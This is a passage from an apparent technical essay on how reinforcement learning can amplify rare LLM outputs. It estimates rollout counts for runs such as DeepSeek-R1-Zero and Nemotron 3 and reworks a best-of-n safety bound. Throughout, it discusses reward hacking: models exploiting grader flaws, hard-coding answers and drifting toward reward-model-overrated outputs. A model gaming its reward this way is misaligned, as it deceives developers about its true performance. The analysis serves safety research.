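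Training can narrow the range of exploits a model produces, just as it can narrow the range of correct solutions. If two exploits work equally well and training happens to reinforce one first, the other may become too rare to find. Rare failures of other kinds can therefore be harder to find in a trained policy than in the base model, even though the trained policy constantly produces the reinforced exploit.

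### Penalties, early stopping and learning rates

Developers can also limit reach on purpose, for example with a KL penalty. With a pass-or-fail score, β = 0.1 and no group normalization, the odds of an output can grow at most 22,000-fold, so a one-in-a-million output can't exceed a rate of about 2.2%. Stopping after 100 steps has the same effect in the idealized model where the odds are multiplied by e^0.1 at each step.

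Such penalties can interfere with learning. *IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested a KL penalty combined with a bonus for keeping the model's choices varied. The combination gave the best results on problems the base model solved in 30% to 60% of attempts. On problems the base model solved in at most one attempt in 16, the combination made training unstable, and removing it gave higher rewards. Developers who want a model to learn hard tasks therefore have a reason to drop the penalty, which would also remove its limit on rare exploits.

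They also found that, on hard problems, drawing a larger group of rollouts for each problem produced more of the rare successes and widened coverage. The best group size grew with the total budget and then levelled off, and groups of 2,048 did no better than groups of 512. In the puzzle experiments, by contrast, dividing the same number of attempts into larger groups made learning less likely, because several successes often fell into the same group. When successes are much rarer than one per group, almost every success falls in a different group, so group size hardly changes the number of successful groups.

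A run can also appear to reach its limit when it has only slowed down. Du and colleagues saw the accuracy of another 1.5-billion-parameter model level off as the scheduled learning rate steadily fell. When they restarted from that point with a constant learning rate, 2,000 more steps raised the share of correct answers from 30.0% to 40.8%, not counting improvements in formatting.

### Fitted performance ceilings

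Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, made the most thorough attempt to measure where reinforcement learning levels off, using more than 400,000 hours of computing on graphics chips. They fitted the average success rate R on held-out mathematics problems to an S-shaped curve in the amount of compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

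Here R₀ is the success rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 hours of a run closely predicted the next 50,000. That run lasted 7,400 steps, about 3.5 times as long as ProRL. The recommended recipe, ScaleRL, had a fitted ceiling of 0.61, the highest of the recipes compared.

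The ceiling depends heavily on engineering choices. The systems that generate rollouts and those that train on them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, which distorts the updates. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The choice of loss function also changed the ceiling substantially, and a larger model reached a higher ceiling. The order and selection of training problems mainly affected how fast a run approached its ceiling.

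This last finding is consistent with the experiments in which easier problems made a hard task learnable. Those easier problems gave the model a first success, which can change what it learns, while reordering problems it already solves occasionally can only save time.

Cheng and colleagues found that fitted ceilings are much less certain when a run is short. Over the first 200 steps, the S-shaped curve and a curve that keeps rising with the logarithm of compute fitted almost equally well. When training continued to step 350, the rising curve was the better fit for the model trained on mathematics, while the model trained on mathematics and programming levelled off. The fitted ceiling for the second model's score on one programming benchmark was 0.485 when compute was measured in hours and 0.380 when it was measured in training steps.

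Even a well-measured ceiling is an average over many problems. A model that levels off at 61% may have gone from one success in a million to near certainty on some problems and made no progress on others, so the ceiling doesn't limit how common a particular rare output can become.

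## How many rollouts training evaluates, and which number belongs in the model

Anyone who models training as best-of-n has to choose n, and the right choice depends on the purpose. The obvious candidate is the number of rollouts the run scores. Published settings put that number in the millions for several open models, and budgets suggest tens of millions to billions for the largest closed runs. But for some purposes the right n is below 100, and for others the number of rollouts hardly matters.

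### Disclosed counts

The training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero is one of the best-documented large runs. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained this 671-billion-parameter model from a base model by reinforcement learning, without examples of reasoning to imitate. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) plots the model's progress over about 10,000 steps. It also reports that a 32-billion-parameter version made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or 512 rollouts. If the full model used the same batch, it made about 5.1 million rollouts. DeepSeek puts the cost of the run at $202,000, which would be about four cents per rollout, including the training.

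| Date | Run | Steps | Rollouts per step | Total rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | about 10,000 | 512 | about 5.1 million |
| 2026 | Ring-2.5-1T-Zero, start of first stage | 2,800 | 512 or 8,192 | 1.4 or 22.9 million |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Super, main stage | – | 4,096 | 410,000 per 100 steps |
| 2026 | Nemotron 3 Ultra, one teacher model | – | 2,048 | 205,000 per 100 steps |
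| 2026 | Qwen3-14B-Base in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* | 200 | 8,192 | 1.6 million |
| 2026 | TTT-Discover on a single problem | 50 | 512 | 25,600 |

The two totals for Ring-2.5-1T-Zero differ because "batch size" and "step" have no fixed meaning. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained this trillion-parameter model with 16 attempts per question, a batch size of 512 and a mini-batch size of 32. If the batch size counts questions, each batch holds 8,192 rollouts and splits into 16 mini-batches of 512 rollouts. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run had the same number of rollouts per batch and mini-batch, and DeepSeek counts each mini-batch as a step. If Tang and colleagues did the same, their first 2,800 steps used 1.4 million rollouts. If they counted each whole batch as a step, those steps used 22.9 million. The first stage then continued on harder data, and two more stages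 of reinforcement learning followed.

NVIDIA's reports on its open Nemotron models are clearer about what batch size counts. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 256 prompts per step, 16 responses per prompt, and a batch size of 4,096. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers the larger successor, reports 128 prompts and a batch size of 2,048 for one of the specialized models behind it. NVIDIA's batch size therefore counts rollouts, and reading it as the number of prompts would overestimate their number sixteenfold.

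The word "rollout" can mislead because it doesn't always mean a full session. NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Super on multi-turn agent tasks with PivotRL, which takes a stored session by an expert model, picks a turn where the policy is unsure what to do, and rewards the policy for an action similar to the expert's. Each attempt covers only one turn, so it takes less compute and a run can include many more attempts. This is also a form of state reuse, because each attempt starts from a point the expert had already reached.

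### Estimates for closed runs

The companies with the largest training runs rarely publish such settings, but dividing a budget by the cost of a rollout gives a rough count. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, cite a projection that OpenAI will spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. That covers all research, not only reinforcement learning, so the estimates below assume that one large run gets between 1% and 10% of it, or $190 million to $1.9 billion.

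In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) estimate the cost of a rollout from the price customers paid for Grok 4's output, $15 per million tokens. They estimate that an attempt at a typical problem from SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, takes about 20,000 tokens. In their experience, leading training tasks already averaged around 100,000 tokens, and they expected about 500,000 within a year. For a shorter task, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* reports that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on AIME problems.

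| Tokens per rollout | Cost at $15 per million tokens | Rollouts for $190 million | Rollouts for $1.9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | $0.18 | 1.1 billion | 11 billion |
| 20,000 | $0.30 | 630 million | 6.3 billion |
| 100,000 | $1.50 | 130 million | 1.3 billion |
| 500,000 | $7.50 | 25 million | 250 million |

At a fixed budget, a task that takes five times as many tokens allows a fifth as many rollouts. Erdil and colleagues cite an observation by Epoch AI that transcripts were getting about five times longer each year, so rollout counts would fall unless budgets grew or tokens became cheaper at the same rate.

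The price is the most disputed input. Erdil and colleagues work for Mechanize, which builds training tasks and has an interest in showing that good ones are worth paying for. In *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) puts the cost of a long rollout at only $0.10 to $1. In the comments, the same writer notes that companies train on many smaller tasks and that customers may pay three times the computing cost. At these lower costs, the same budgets would buy 190 million to 19 billion rollouts, so the full range is 25 million to 19 billion. The prices date from 2025, and cheaper tokens would raise every count in proportion. But Grok's price covers only generating text, and training on that text costs extra.

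Counting tasks instead of dollars gives a partial check. Barber and Denain report that most training tasks cost $200 to $2,000, and that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in a year. A billion dollars would buy 500,000 to 5 million such tasks. Erdil and colleagues assume 64 attempts per task in each run, which gives 32 million to 320 million rollouts per run. They attribute the 64 to DeepSeek-R1, but DeepSeek's supplement gives 16 for the smaller model, which would lower the range to 8 million to 80 million. Erdil and colleagues also assume that a developer reuses each task in about five runs, so the total over all runs would be about five times as high.

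None of these estimates comes near a trillion. A trillion rollouts would cost about $40 billion at R1-Zero's four cents each, twice OpenAI's projected spending on research computing for the year, and $7.5 trillion at $7.50 each. But a single agent rollout can contain many trials. If a coding agent tests its program 20 times in a session, 25 million rollouts contain 500 million tests, and the agent sees each result before writing the next version.

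### Attempts at one question and attempts in total

R1-Zero's 5.1 million rollouts were spread over many questions. Training ran for 10,000 steps with 32 questions per step, so it sampled 320,000 questions, counting repeats, and generated 16 rollouts each time. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning questions in its training data. If R1-Zero trained on exactly those, each question came up about four times and received about 64 rollouts. With a pool of 200,000 questions, each would have come up 1.6 times on average and received about 26 rollouts.

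Whether n should be 64 or 5.1 million depends on whether a success on one question helps with others. Suppose a trick solves only one question, and the base model tries it once in 10,000 attempts. It has about a 0.6% chance of appearing in 64 attempts, and the five million rollouts on other questions don't raise that chance. A general habit, such as checking an answer by substituting it back into the problem, could appear on any question. If the base model does this once in 10,000 attempts, the habit has a 56% chance of appearing in the first 8,192 rollouts and would appear about 500 times over the whole run even if training never made it more common.

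The per-question count is also a poor guide to the training set as a whole. If each of the 80,000 questions had its own trick with a one-in-10,000 chance of turning up per attempt, the run would find about 500 of them, though it would probably miss any particular one. A developer worried about an exploit in one specific task should therefore count the attempts at that task, while a developer who wants to know whether training will find an exploit anywhere should count the attempts across all tasks.

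Learning carries over between questions. DeepSeek tested R1-Zero on MATH, a set of competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% near the start of training to about 90%. DeepSeek removed training questions that shared sequences of ten words with the test questions, although this filter can miss reworded questions. Apart from such leaks, R1-Zero made no training attempts at the test problems, so an n based on attempts per question would be zero. Similarly, when NVIDIA trained the general reasoning teacher for Nemotron 3 Ultra on subjects such as the humanities and sociology, the teacher's scores also improved in mathematics, programming and science.

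Developers rely on this transfer when they choose tasks. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed at a task at least once in 64 or 128 attempts before they trained it on that task. But one suggested including some tasks with a success rate of zero, since progress on the others can make them solvable.

### One run, five values of n

R1-Zero is a useful test case for the different ways of choosing n.

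| Way of counting | Value for R1-Zero | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts at one question | about 26 to 64 | How rare can a solution be if the model must find it on this question? |
| Rollouts before the first update | 8,192 | What would sampling from the unchanged base model have found? |
| All rollouts | about 5.1 million | How many chances did a general behaviour have to appear? |
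| Nominal candidates after repeated selection | up to about 10^753 | How much likelier could perfect selection and copying make an output? |
| Pass@k match on the hardest MATH problems | about 3 to 15 | How many base-model attempts give the same chance of a correct answer? |

If the full run generated outputs in the same large batches as the smaller one, only the first 8,192 rollouts came from the base model. The rest came from policies that training had already changed, so the 5.1 million rollouts aren't independent draws from one distribution. DeepSeek counted how often R1-Zero wrote the word "wait", which often marks where the model reconsiders its reasoning. The word was nearly absent early in training and became common only after step 8,000, or about four million rollouts.

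The figure of 10^753 comes from applying the n^M result to the run. At 8,192 rollouts per batch, R1-Zero drew about 625 batches, each from a newly updated policy. If every batch had acted as an exact round of best-of-16 with perfect copying, the run would match 16^625 independent draws, or about 10^753. Real updates are much weaker, and the result depends heavily on how weak they are. If each of the 10,000 steps raised the odds of an output by 0.1%, the odds would grow by a factor of about 22,000 over the run. At 1% per step, they would grow by a factor of about 10^43. The 10^753 figure is therefore an upper bound on how much selection could amplify an output, and a poor estimate of the actual amplification.

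Copying can also lose much of what selection gained. In one explicit round of selection and copying, Tang and colleagues drew several answers to each question from their trained model, kept the shortest correct one, removed redundant passages, and trained the original base model on the results. Accuracy on AIME 2026 rose from 84.2% to 88.1%, so little or nothing was lost. NVIDIA had more mixed results when it distilled its specialized teachers into Nemotron 3 Ultra. The final model closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, but overtook the teacher on a benchmark of command-line tasks. NVIDIA attributes the weak results to skills that need lines of reasoning the student rarely produces. Repeated selection depends on the same rare outputs.

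At the other extreme, the number of attempts the base model needs to match one R1-Zero attempt may be small. If the base model solved every one of the hardest MATH problems 55% of the time, three attempts would give it a 91% chance of solving each, just above R1-Zero's 90% with one. If it always solved half the problems and solved the rest 10% of the time, it would need about 15 attempts. DeepSeek's averages don't show which case is closer to the truth, and a few very hard problems could push the number much higher.

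The pass@k match is far below the nominal number because correct answers to these problems were already common before training. Training only had to raise the odds of success about sevenfold, from 1.2 to 9, and the probability of success cannot exceed 1. Training could amplify an output that started at one in a billion far more. A small pass@k match on ordinary problems is therefore no evidence that training cannot make a rare exploit common.

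### The bounded-search argument after the correction

The best-of-n safety bound covers only the first 8,192 of R1-Zero's 5.1 million rollouts, because after that the probability of a harmful output can change at every step. If that probability stayed at one in a trillion, the chance of at least one harmful output among all 5.1 million rollouts would be at most about one in 200,000.

A corrected version adds up the risk step by step. If step t draws n_t rollouts from a policy that produces harmful outputs with probability p_t, the chance that at least one appears during training is at most the expected value of

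n₁p₁ + n₂p₂ + n₃p₃ + …

This bound holds for any training method that generates rollouts, but it is useful only if someone can show that p_t stays small. Suppose p_t starts at one in a trillion and doubles every 500 steps, a rise of about 0.14% per step. After 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts, the bound is 39%, compared with one in 200,000 if p_t had stayed constant. This can happen even if the harmful output never appears or earns any reward, because training on related outputs can raise its probability, as it did in the tool-switching puzzles.

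The bounded-search argument is strongest against a particular extreme solution when no other output earns partial credit. If only one 30-bit string triggers a flaw in the grader, R1-Zero's 5.1 million rollouts would have less than a 0.5% chance of including it, even if every rollout tried a different string. Here n should be the total number of rollouts. Longer agent tasks reduce that number, which makes the string harder to find. Partial credit for other strings would remove this protection.

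A claim that training cannot reach a very high proxy score is much weaker, because many different outputs usually earn a high score and training can approach them through small improvements that add up. Training may need only a few steps to do harm this way. In one of DeepSeek's runs, the score from a reward model for helpfulness kept rising over about 700 steps while the trained model's success on Codeforces programming problems fell. The policy had shifted as a whole towards answers that the reward model overrated, without any single extreme output being involved.

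A high proxy score doesn't imply a harmful output either, and this gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on counting rollouts. Exact selection leaves the proportions among equally good outputs unchanged. Let h be the base model's probability of a harmful output with the top score, and g its probability of a harmless one with the same score. However long the selection continues, the harmful share approaches

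h / (h + g).

With h at one in a trillion and g at one in a thousand, the trained policy would produce a harmful output about once in a billion attempts. If harmless top-scoring outputs occurred only once in 10^15 attempts, about 99.9% of the policy's outputs would be harmful. The danger therefore depends more on the ratio of harmful to harmless top-scoring outputs than on how rare the harmful ones are.

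Harder tasks make this comparison worse, because honest solutions become rarer while an exploit may stay as easy as before. Prime Intellect's hidden word spread fastest when the visible task was almost impossible. The rule of thumb that a model should succeed at least once in 128 attempts limits the problem if those successes are honest. In that case, g is at least about 1/128, and exact selection would raise the rate of a one-in-a-trillion exploit no more than 128-fold. But the grader usually counts these successes, and it would count an exploit as one. Barber and Denain's interviewees named exploits of the grader as a top concern.

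Real training also changes the proportions. In the *SimHack* experiments, hard-coding displaced ordinary mistakes that earned the same reward, probably because it worked on many problems. An exploit that carries over between tasks can therefore become far more common than h / (h + g) predicts.

A KL penalty against a fixed base model could restore a firm limit on how much more likely training can make an output. With scores between 0 and 1 and no group normalization, keeping an output that starts at one in a trillion below one in a million requires a penalty strength β of at least 0.072. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter run used 0.001, which in the same idealized model would allow training to multiply an output's probability by up to e^1000, or about 10^434. The run also replaced the reference policy with the latest policy every 400 steps, so even this limit applied only between replacements.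 Tang and colleagues used a penalty a tenth as strong in their first stage, with the same replacement schedule. The penalty kept training stable in that stage, and in tests on a smaller model the reward collapsed without it. They dropped the penalty in the second stage because they expected it to restrict exploration.
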